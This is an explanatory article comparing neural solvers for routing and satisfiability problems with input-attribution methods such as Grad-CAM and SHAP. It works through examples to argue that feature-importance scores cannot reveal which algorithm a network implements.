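# Explaining Neural Networks That Solve Combinatorial Problems: Algorithms Versus Feature Importance

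## Combinatorial problems and the networks trained to solve them

A combinatorial problem, such as planning a delivery round, is one whose answer is a discrete arrangement, such as an order of cities or a list of true and false values. The arrangement must satisfy constraints and may also have to keep a quantity such as total distance low. A neural solver is a neural network trained to produce solutions to such a problem, or the decisions that build a solution. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) traces the idea to 1985, when Hopfield and Tank applied a network to small routing problems. Their network started from scratch on each new case, whereas most later work trains a network once on many random cases and then runs it on new ones. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 methods for vehicle routing alone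 since 2015.

Nobody writes down the rules that such a network follows. When a learned solver returns a surprisingly bad route, its operators cannot easily tell whether the map was unlike the training maps or whether a normally sound rule failed. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) give this difficulty as a reason for examining the network's internals in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*. An explanation of the route could be a list of the inputs that mattered to it or a description of the algorithm that the network carries out. A list of inputs need not describe the algorithm.

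### Three problems

In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the task is to find the shortest tour, a route that visits every city on a list exactly once and returns to its start. An instance is one concrete case, with particular cities in particular places. For example, suppose city B lies 3 km north of city A, C lies 4 km east of A, and D lies 4 km west of A. In a straight line, B is then 5 km from both C and D, and C is 8 km from D. The shortest of the three possible tours is A–C–B–D–A, at 18 km. The other two, A–B–C–D–A and A–B–D–C–A, are 20 km each. With n cities there are (n−1)!/2 tours, which comes to 181,440 for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty.

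The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, customer demands and a vehicle capacity. Every route starts and ends at the depot, the demands on one route may not exceed the capacity, and the goal is to minimize the total distance. Suppose A is the depot, customers B, C and D each need one crate, and the van holds two. The 18 km tour is no longer allowed because it would carry three crates. The best plan serves B and C on one trip (12 km) and D on another (8 km), for a total of 20 km.

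An instance of Boolean satisfiability is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false. The basic problem is to decide whether some assignment makes the whole formula true, with no quantity to minimize. For example, setting y to true satisfies "(x or y) and (not x or y)", whatever x is. If a third condition, "and (not y)", is added, no assignment works, because the first two conditions together require y to be true.

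No known algorithm solves every instance of any of these problems in polynomial time. Practitioners therefore use two kinds of algorithm. Kool and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which guarantee the best solution, from heuristics, which give up that guarantee to save computation. Concorde is the standard exact solver for the TSP.

### Two classical procedures

Nearest neighbour is one of the simplest heuristics. It starts at some city, repeatedly goes to the closest unvisited city until none is left, and then returns to the start. From A, it goes to B, 3 km away. C and D are both 5 km from B, so suppose it goes to C. It then travels 8 km to D, the only city left, and 4 km back to A. The resulting tour, A–B–C–D–A, is 20 km long.

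The usual measure of such a shortfall is the optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution's objective value exceeds the best known value. Here it is (20 − 18)/18, or 11.1%. On random maps of 100 cities, Kool and colleagues measured an average gap of 24.73% for nearest neighbour.

Swapping two edges, known as 2-opt, starts from a finished tour and repairs it:

1. Remove two edges, which leaves two separate paths.
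2. Join the paths the other way round, which reverses the direction of travel along one of them.
3. Keep the new tour if it is shorter; otherwise restore the old one.
4. Continue until no pair of edges yields an improvement.

On the 20 km tour, replacing A–B (3 km) and C–D (8 km) with A–C (4 km) and B–D (5 km) saves 2 km and gives the shortest tour, A–C–B–D–A. On larger maps, 2-opt often stops at a tour that no single swap can improve but that is still not the shortest. The Lin–Kernighan heuristic chains several swaps together. Most neural solvers are compared with Helsgaun's implementation of this heuristic, the classical program LKH, now in its third version, LKH-3.

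### Building a tour with a network

Many neural solvers work constructively, appending one city at a time as nearest neighbour does. The Attention Model (AM) of Kool and colleagues established the design that others followed.

An encoder turns each city's two coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers, then passes all the vectors through attention layers. Each layer updates every city's vector with a weighted mixture of the other cities' vectors, using weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. Afterwards a city's vector can carry information about its surroundings as well as its own position. The encoder runs once per instance.

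A decoder then runs once for every city that the tour still needs. Its input is a context: the average of all the city vectors, the vector of the city just visited and the vector of the city where the tour began. From this context the decoder computes a query vector q, and from each city's vector a key k. The score of a city is

u = 10 · tanh(q·k / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The score is high when query and key point in similar directions, and it always lies between −10 and 10. A mask next sets the score of every visited city to minus infinity. The remaining scores become probabilities through the softmax function, which divides each city's eᵘ by the sum of eᵘ over all cities. If the tour has gone from A to C, for instance, and the scores are 6 for B and 4 for D, then B gets probability 0.88 and D 0.12. The program either takes the most probable city (greedy decoding) or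 draws one at random, adds it to the tour, updates the context and the mask, and repeats.

For the CVRP, the mask also removes customers whose demand no longer fits in the van. However, Kool and colleagues note that many practical problems have constraints that simple masking cannot enforce. Satisfiability is a clear example, since no quick check can determine in general whether a half-finished assignment has a valid completion.

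Programmers wrote the loop, the mask, and the rule that a city never moves once placed, so much of the procedure is known in advance. The unknown part is what makes the network score one city higher than another.

### AM, POMO and LEHD

AM, one of three routing models that recur in the research on explanation, has three attention layers in its encoder and a single lightweight one in its decoder. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with the length of finished tours as the only feedback. The network samples a tour from its own probabilities, and the training program compares its length with that of a greedy tour by the best version of the network so far. Training then makes the choices in the sampled tour more probable if that tour is shorter and less probable if it is longer.

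*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) keeps this design, with six encoder layers, but changes the training. A round trip can start at any of its cities, so A–C–B–D–A and C–B–D–A–C are the same tour. During training, POMO therefore builds one tour from every possible starting city and compares each tour's length with the average. With the same network and decoding, this cut the greedy gap on 100 cities from 3.51% to 1.07%. The figure most often quoted for POMO, 0.14%, comes from taking the best of 800 tours, one from each of 100 starting cities on each of eight flipped or rotated copies of the map. An account of how the network builds a single tour would leave out this selection.

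LEHD ("light encoder, heavy decoder"), introduced by Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, reverses the proportions, with one encoder layer and six decoder layers. At every step, the decoder recomputes the vectors for the starting city, the current city and the unvisited cities, leaving out the other visited cities. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation when six layers run at each step, so Luo and colleagues used supervised learning instead, with a million 100-city instances solved by Concorde. Because any stretch of an optimal tour is an optimal path between its two ends, they could cut random stretches out of each solution and train the network to predict the next city on them. The training data contain Concorde's answers but not the steps that produced them, so there is no reason to expect LEHD to implement Concorde's algorithm.

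| | AM | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Decoder layers | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| City vectors during construction | fixed | fixed | recomputed at every step |
| Training signal | length, against the network's own greedy tour | length, against the average over all starting cities | next city in an optimal tour |
| Gap on 100 random cities, one greedy tour | 4.53% | 1.07% | 0.58% |

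The gaps in the last row come from each model's own paper. The models' gaps diverge on maps larger than those they trained on. At 1,000 cities, Luo and colleagues measured a gap of 40.57% for POMO, even with its eight copies of the map, and 3.17% for greedy LEHD. They credit LEHD's heavy decoder, because a POMO network they trained on solved instances also did badly on large maps. *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) likewise reports that a stronger decoder significantly improved POMO's performance on large CVRP instances.

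The decoder is probably not the only cause. When Luo and colleagues trained LEHD by reinforcement learning on 50-city maps, its gap at 1,000 cities was 46.4%, against 6.6% for supervised training with the same computing budget. The reinforcement learning run had not converged, so the comparison is rough. POMO and LEHD differ in both training and architecture, so a difference in their behavior cannot be assumed to come from only one of them.

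### Neural and classical solvers in 2026

The best networks now come close to LKH-3 on the maps that researchers usually test, where cities are scattered evenly at random. Ba and colleagues report a gap of 0.033% at 1,000 cities for one network, GenSCO. They then ran the solvers on 228 benchmark instances of up to 100,000 cities, many taken from real geography and chip designs. LKH-3 stayed at about 0.03%, while the best network, DRHG, averaged 1.71%. Greedy LEHD averaged 16.19% on the 186 instances it could finish, and GenSCO averaged 28.21% on 197. Nearest neighbour averaged 25.88% on all 228. A small gap on evenly scattered cities is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a routing method that works in general.

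Newer neural solvers have narrowed the gap with classical ones on random maps. ResizeCO, the subject of *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026), was trained on 500-city maps and beat the fastest setting of LKH-3 on both quality and time on 1,000-city maps. At that setting, LKH-3 runs one trial and leaves a gap of 0.139% in 23 seconds. With 32 trials, it reduces the gap to 0.036% in 56 seconds. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still finds a considerable gap between general neural solvers and hybrids, which run Lin–Kernighan or a similar search inside their loop. People wrote that search, so part of a hybrid's algorithm is already known.

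### Three questions about one decision

In the four-city example, the van has driven from A to C, B and D remain, and a solver selects B. We can ask three questions about this choice.

Grad-CAM and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, are designed to show which inputs affected this choice by scoring each city's influence on the output. Suppose that B's position scores highest, followed by D's and then A's.

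This solution is good because the complete tour is 18 km and every alternative is 20 km. From C, finishing by way of B (C–B–D–A) takes 14 km, and finishing by way of D (C–D–B–A) takes 16 km. This would still be true if a person had drawn the tour by hand.

At least three procedures could have produced the choice of B. A nearest-neighbour rule picks B because it is 5 km away and D is 8 km away. A sweeping rule that takes the cities in anticlockwise order around A also picks B, since north comes before west. So does a look-ahead rule that compares both ways of finishing the tour and takes the shorter. The earlier move from A to C is evidence against the nearest-neighbour rule, which would have gone to B first, but it fits the other two. The ranking of B, D and A cannot distinguish between those two, because both use all three positions, and neither can the length of the tour.

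Moving B from 3 km north of A to 3 km south distinguishes the two rules. Every distance stays the same, so the look-ahead rule still goes from C to B and produces an 18 km route. The sweeping rule now reaches D before B and produces a 20 km route. Researchers have proposed both kinds of behaviour for real networks. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) suggest that AM sweeps anticlockwise and POMO clockwise, while LEHD's internal vectors carry information about several cities it has yet to visit.

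## What Grad-CAM and SHAP tell us about a classifier

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "doctor" or "nurse" for a photograph. Grad-CAM and SHAP are both input attribution methods, but they calculate their scores differently, so they can rank the same inputs in different orders even when both calculations are correct.

### How Grad-CAM scores regions of an image

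Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Filters in the last convolutional layer tend to respond to recognizable parts of objects, and their maps still keep a rough record of position. Grad-CAM therefore usually works on that layer:

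1. Choose a class and take the network's score for it, y, before the softmax.
2. For each feature map Aᵏ, calculate the gradient of y at every position, meaning how fast the score would change if the map's value there rose slightly. The average over all Z positions is the map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, position by position.
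4. Apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with two positions, one covering a stethoscope and the other a hat. The first map has the values 4 and 1 at these positions, and its weight for "doctor" is 0.5. The second has the values 0 and 3, with a weight of −0.4. The stethoscope scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 0 = 2. The hat scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into 0.

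Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because regions with negative scores probably belong to other classes. Removing it raised the error in locating objects on a standard image benchmark from 59.65% to 74.98%. The heatmap is coarse, at 14 × 14 positions for VGG-16, and the program enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

To see whether the heatmaps matched the network's behaviour, Selvaraju and colleagues also masked patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM scores was 0.254, which was higher than for the three earlier methods they compared (0.168 to 0.220) but still weak.

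### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which works for any model. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are input features and the payoff is the prediction.

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the score of feature i is

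φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the features in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The score is thus the average change that i makes when features arrive one at a time in random order.

Take the function f = 2a + b + ab at a = b = 1, and let 0 stand for a missing feature. The output is 0 with neither feature, 2 with a alone, 1 with b alone, and 4 with both.

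| Order of arrival | Change from a | Change from b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| b, then a | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The scores sum to 4, the full output. The term ab contributes 1 only when both features are present, and SHAP splits that 1 equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of adding up feature scores has all of the following properties:

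- Local accuracy: the scores and the baseline output add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

The theorem assumes a rule for filling in missing features, and the scores depend on that rule. If the baseline for a in the example were 1 instead of 0, a would score 0 and b would score 2, which reverses their ranking. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction over the values that the missing features could take, given the known ones. This is hard to calculate, so programs often draw the missing values as if they were independent of the known ones. For a medical record, that could mean pairing a child's height with an adult's weight, and the model's output for that combination may mean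 little. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) lists the handling of correlated features like these among the main weaknesses of SHAP.

The number of sets also doubles with each extra feature, so 30 features give more than a billion. Practical versions therefore estimate the scores. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of sets. It is closely related to LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of one input. Gradient SHAP instead averages gradients at points between the input and background examples.

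### The doctor and nurse classifier

Attribution scores suit a classifier well. A classifier produces a single score for the chosen class, so it is clear what the attribution should explain. The evidence for that score usually lies in an identifiable part of the input, such as a white coat or a stethoscope. Someone who knows the subject can then judge whether the highlighted part ought to matter, without knowing how the network calculated the score.

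In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained to recognize everyday objects and trained it further to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

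The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and its heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

Selvaraju and colleagues drew a useful hypothesis from the heatmaps, and the retraining supported it. But the experiment does not show that the heatmaps were necessary. Sorting the network's errors by sex would probably have revealed the same problem, and they did not compare the two approaches.

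### Does the heatmap depend on what the network learned?

A heatmap can look sensible for reasons unrelated to the network. An edge detector, which needs no training, will often highlight the object a person would consider relevant because objects have sharp outlines. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether heatmaps change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

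The parameter-randomisation test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially, as did plain maps of the gradient at each pixel. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed the test because it gave nearly the same picture even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail, failed for the same reason.

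Integrated gradients sums gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. With several blocks of layers randomized, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer correlated at all with the original. A user judging by eye could easily miss the change. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Grad-CAM and gradient maps changed again.

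These failures cast doubt on an earlier user study. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown 54 online workers heatmaps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, a less accurate network, for images that both classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16 more reliable by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backprop. Both methods later failed the randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues point out that such heatmaps may still reflect a network's architecture. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, so the workers may have been responding to that difference and not to anything the networks had learned.

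The test also has a weakness, because its outcome depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop then highlighted the correct object for the trained network and something visibly different for a random one. It may have failed earlier because, when an image contains a single object, it can produce that object's outline for both a trained network and a random one.

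### Can attribution separate a useful clue from a useless one?

The doctor and nurse example also assumed that the network uses highlighted features to tell the classes apart. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Feature salience* with photos of cats and dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, which made it a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared.

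The networks did learn to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph, was 0.92 on images like those in training. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

Yet the attribution scores hardly reflected this. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average score whether or not the watermark had been a useful clue in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's score, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

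Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Gradient SHAP but not Grad-CAM. When they reversed the colour encoding so that darker pixels had higher values, the networks classified just as well, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark's area a lower score with the watermark than without it. Because they used the absolute values of the scores, they would have missed a clue that changed only the sign.

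Hinns and Martens (2025) are more optimistic in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They combine scores for named image segments, such as a dog's eyes, across many images, and report that the resulting tables reveal reliance on backgrounds and watermarks even when performance on unfamiliar images barely changes. The findings of Clark and colleagues make this hard to interpret, because a watermark can attract high scores without being a useful clue. We would also expect stable performance from a network that ignores the watermark.

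A highlighted watermark or face is therefore a reason to test further, for example by removing the feature or retraining on data without the correlation.

### When methods disagree

Many users apply several attribution methods to the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

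Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, they compared the 11 words each method scored highest, and most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of these words. On images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

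We should expect some disagreement because the methods measure different things. In the earlier example, the gradients of f at a = b = 1 are 3 for a and 2 for b, while the SHAP scores are 2.5 and 1.5. The gradient describes the effect of a small change from the current input, while SHAP describes the whole difference from a baseline. In practice, users rarely know which of these they need. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

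### Do the explanations help people?

Saliency maps could plausibly help in hospitals, since radiologists know what evidence of disease looks like. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there and at two other sites, one in the USA and one in Vietnam. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of its positive findings were wrong, so a reliable warning of errors would have been useful.

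The Grad-CAM heatmaps passed the randomisation test but often highlighted the wrong place. For the convolutional network, the heatmap peaked inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, while points marked by other radiologists fell inside it for 88.8%. For the second network, a vision transformer that uses attention layers as the routing models do, the heatmap peaked inside the outlined area for only 38.1% of findings.

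Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence raised the detector's AUROC by at most 0.011, and lowered it by 0.023 for the convolutional network in Vietnam. Their explanation is that a confident false alarm also comes from strong apparent evidence inside the chest, so its heatmap looks as plausible as that of a correct finding. However, concentration on the chest is a coarse measure, and a radiologist might notice something it misses. No radiologists used the heatmaps to make decisions.

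Studies with human readers give that hope only limited support. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rate heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but gains in accuracy are less common. In one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap, so almost all of the improvement came from the prediction. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of an explanation, 31% were wrong.

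Results outside medicine are also mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that feature scores helped people who already had some knowledge of the task in one experiment, but tended to make people rely too much on wrong predictions in another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people given explanations written by a language model followed the AI more often but were no more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as trust.

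*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, however, reports a benefit from explanations in a study of 50 dermatologists. They diagnosed the same images first with AI support and then with explanations added, so familiarity with the images may have contributed to the improvement. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* also reports a benefit, in detecting diabetic eye disease. Its network was built to be interpretable, and the explanations were boxes around the image patches that contributed most to the class score. Only six ophthalmologists took part, three of whom co-wrote the paper. In both studies, specialists could compare the explanation with what they knew about the disease. The neurosurgeons could do the same but gained little, so expertise does not guarantee that an explanation will help.

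## Can input attribution identify an algorithm?

Methods that score inputs using only a model's outputs, such as SHAP and input gradients, cannot identify the model's algorithm. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so two solvers that work differently but always give the same output for the same input get the same scores. This argument is limited because some attribution methods look inside the network and two trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function.

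### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made implementation invariance a formal requirement for attribution methods in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients. A method satisfies this requirement if its scores are always identical for two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, however different they are inside. They reasoned that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, a definition that does not mention the implementation. Training can also reach different weights that produce the same function, and they did not want scores to depend on those differences.

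Gradients satisfy the requirement because of the chain rule. If an output f depends on an intermediate quantity h, which depends on an input x, then df/dx = df/dh · dh/dx. Another network that computes the same function may have a different h, but the product is still the slope of that function. Integrated gradients adds up these slopes, so it is invariant too.

SHAP uses only the model's average output when some features are known and others are missing. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that this average depends only on the input-output function. Two models that compute the same function therefore get the same SHAP values, whether the missing values are drawn independently of the known ones or conditionally on them, provided both models get the same treatment.

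Newer methods are designed to keep the property. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves it for a method that follows a causal graph. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which scores pairs of inputs, defends it as a way to keep out "unimportant aspects of model structure". Those aspects matter most to someone who wants to know the algorithm. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

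### The largest of three numbers

Suppose a program has to find the largest of 3, 5 and 7. It could scan the list and remember the largest number so far, comparing 3 with 5 and then 5 with 7. Or it could run a knockout tournament, comparing 5 with 7 and then 7 with 3, a pair the scan never compares. With eight numbers, the scan makes seven comparisons one after another, while the tournament finishes in three rounds.

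To calculate the Shapley values, count an absent number as 0. The table shows how much each arrival raises the maximum.

| Order of arrival | Rise from 3 | Rise from 5 | Rise from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 7, 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5, 3, 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5, 7, 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 7, 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Both programs have the values 1, 2 and 4, because every entry is a difference between two maxima and both programs return the same maxima. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for calculating the Shapley values of a maximum from the sorted inputs alone.

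Other attribution methods give different scores, but each method still scores both programs the same. The gradient is (0, 0, 1), because the 7 is the only number where a small change affects the result. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0, 0, 7). The difference between (0, 0, 7) and (1, 2, 4) comes entirely from how each method divides the credit, not from whether a program looks at one number or weighs all three. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference for the minimum of 1 and 3, where integrated gradients credits only the 1 and the Shapley value credits each number with half. They considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

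Lundberg and Lee's user study also involved a maximum. They asked 52 people to divide a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where the highest score determined the profit. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods. Participants could divide the money sensibly without knowing how anyone had found the highest score. The result therefore supports SHAP as a way to share credit, which is a different task from describing a procedure.

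### A minimum spanning tree

A spanning tree connects every point of a network without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree does this with the lowest total edge weight. In a triangle whose edges PQ, QR and PR have weights 1, 2 and 3, the minimum spanning tree consists of PQ and QR, with a total weight of 3.

Kruskal's algorithm, as *Successive minimum spanning trees* (2019) describes it, processes the edges in order of increasing weight and keeps those that join two separate components. It takes PQ, then QR, and rejects PR. Prim's algorithm grows one tree from a starting point, always adding the lightest edge that reaches a new point. If it starts at R, it takes QR first and PQ second, the reverse of Kruskal's order.

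Raising the cost of PQ or QR by 0.1 raises the total by 0.1, while a small change to PR has no effect. The gradient of the total cost is therefore (1, 1, 0) under both algorithms. This just restates the solution, with a 1 for each edge in the tree and a 0 for the edge left out.

This happens whenever the task is to minimize a linear cost. Let c list the costs of the available items, and let x contain a 1 for every item that a solution uses and a 0 for every other item. The lowest possible cost is

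C(c) = min c·x, taken over all valid x.

If one solution x* is strictly better than the rest, it stays the best when the costs c change slightly. The optimal value C(c) therefore equals c·x* near c, and its derivative with respect to cᵢ is x*ᵢ. *Differentiable Combinatorial Losses through Generalized Gradients of Linear Programs* (2019) uses the same fact to train networks. It runs a combinatorial algorithm and derives the gradient from the solution, so exhaustive search would yield the same gradient as the fastest algorithm.

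The TSP has this form when the inputs are distances. In the earlier four-city example, the gradient of the shortest tour's length is 1 for A–C, C–B, B–D and D–A, and 0 for A–B and C–D. Most neural solvers take coordinates as input, but anyone with the map and the tour can still work out the gradient without running the solver again. For example, moving B north by 100 metres lengthens the legs to C and D by about 60 metres each, so the tour grows by about 120 metres.

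### Discrete choices and missing inputs

The gradient above is for the tour's length. The gradient of the tour itself is usually zero, because moving a city by a few metres rarely changes the best order. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) describes such a solver's output as piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the solution changes. For training, the paper replaces the output with a smoother function that is somewhat less faithful to the original. An attribution calculated on the smoother function would explain that function rather than the original solver.

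With a neural solver, we can avoid the problem by explaining the score of the next city instead of the choice. But scores can be nearly flat too. In the Attention Model, each score is 10 · tanh(z) for some number z. At z = 0 the slope is 10, but at z = 3, where the score is 9.95, it is only about 0.1. A city with a high score may therefore have a very small gradient. Integrated gradients was designed for this situation, since it also includes slopes at points between the input and the baseline.

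SHAP has a different difficulty, because the analyst must choose what replaces the missing inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses this choice as one of two factors that distinguish 24 algorithms for Shapley values. Unlike a photograph, which is still a photograph with a grey patch over part of it, a combinatorial problem may have no solution when a part is missing.

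In the triangle, for example, no spanning tree exists if only PQ remains. To compute Shapley values for the edges, we therefore have to choose a cost M for having no tree. The values are then 0.5 − M/3 for PQ, 1 − M/3 for QR and 1.5 − M/3 for PR. They are negative because each edge helps to avoid the penalty. With M = 10, the unused edge PR scores −1.83, about 65% of PQ's −2.83. With M = 100, it scores −31.83, about 97% of PQ's −32.83. How important PR looks relative to the edges in the tree therefore depends on an arbitrary penalty.

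Satisfiability is easier in this respect, because deleting a condition leaves a valid formula. The contradictory formula from earlier, "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y)", becomes satisfiable if we delete any one of its three conditions. If the payoff is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise, each condition scores 1/3, because the contradiction needs all three. The scores are the same for a program that tries every assignment and one that reasons from the conditions.

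A constructive solver complicates attribution further because each choice depends on earlier ones. Once the van has gone from A to C and then to B, only D is left. The mask gives D a probability of 1 wherever it lies, so no input influences this last choice, although D's position may have affected every choice before it. If the analyst instead lets the earlier choices vary with the input, the output to explain is the whole tour, and the problem of zero gradients returns.

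### What the impossibility theorems prove

So far we have assumed that attributions at least describe the function well. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) challenge that assumption in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their main results cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

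Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who sees only the scores and has to decide how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether increasing a feature would raise the output. They prove that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing.

An attribution score can be the same whether a further small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. For example, a model's only feature might go from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1 while the output also goes from 0 to 1. Any complete attribution method must give the feature a score of 1, the full change in output. If the output rose steadily, a further small increase in the feature would probably raise it again. But if the output rose to 2 halfway and was falling by the time the feature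 reached 1, the same increase would probably lower it.

These worst-case results do not imply that SHAP misleads for every network, and they do not apply when we know that the model is simple. In a linear model, for example, the SHAP score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so anyone who knows the value can recover the direction of the feature's effect. Plain gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues find them reliable for questions about very small changes. For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the model repeatedly on the inputs in question. For example, we can test whether moving B would change a route by moving B and running the solver.

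Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems show that attribution scores may fail to reveal the function a network computes. Implementation invariance raises a separate problem, because even complete knowledge of that function would not distinguish the scan from the tournament.

### Methods that look inside the network

The invariance argument as it stands does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of an internal layer. Two networks can compute the same function with different feature maps and so produce different heatmaps.

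This does not make Grad-CAM a guide to the algorithm. In the earlier example, the heatmap gave the stethoscope a score of 2 and the hat a score of 0. Suppose the network next sums each feature map over its two positions. If we inserted a convolutional layer before the sum to swap the positions, the sums would stay the same, and so would every output. Grad-CAM applied to this new last convolutional layer would give the hat 2 and the stethoscope 0. The implementation and the heatmap have both changed, but a user would wrongly conclude that the network now relies on hats.

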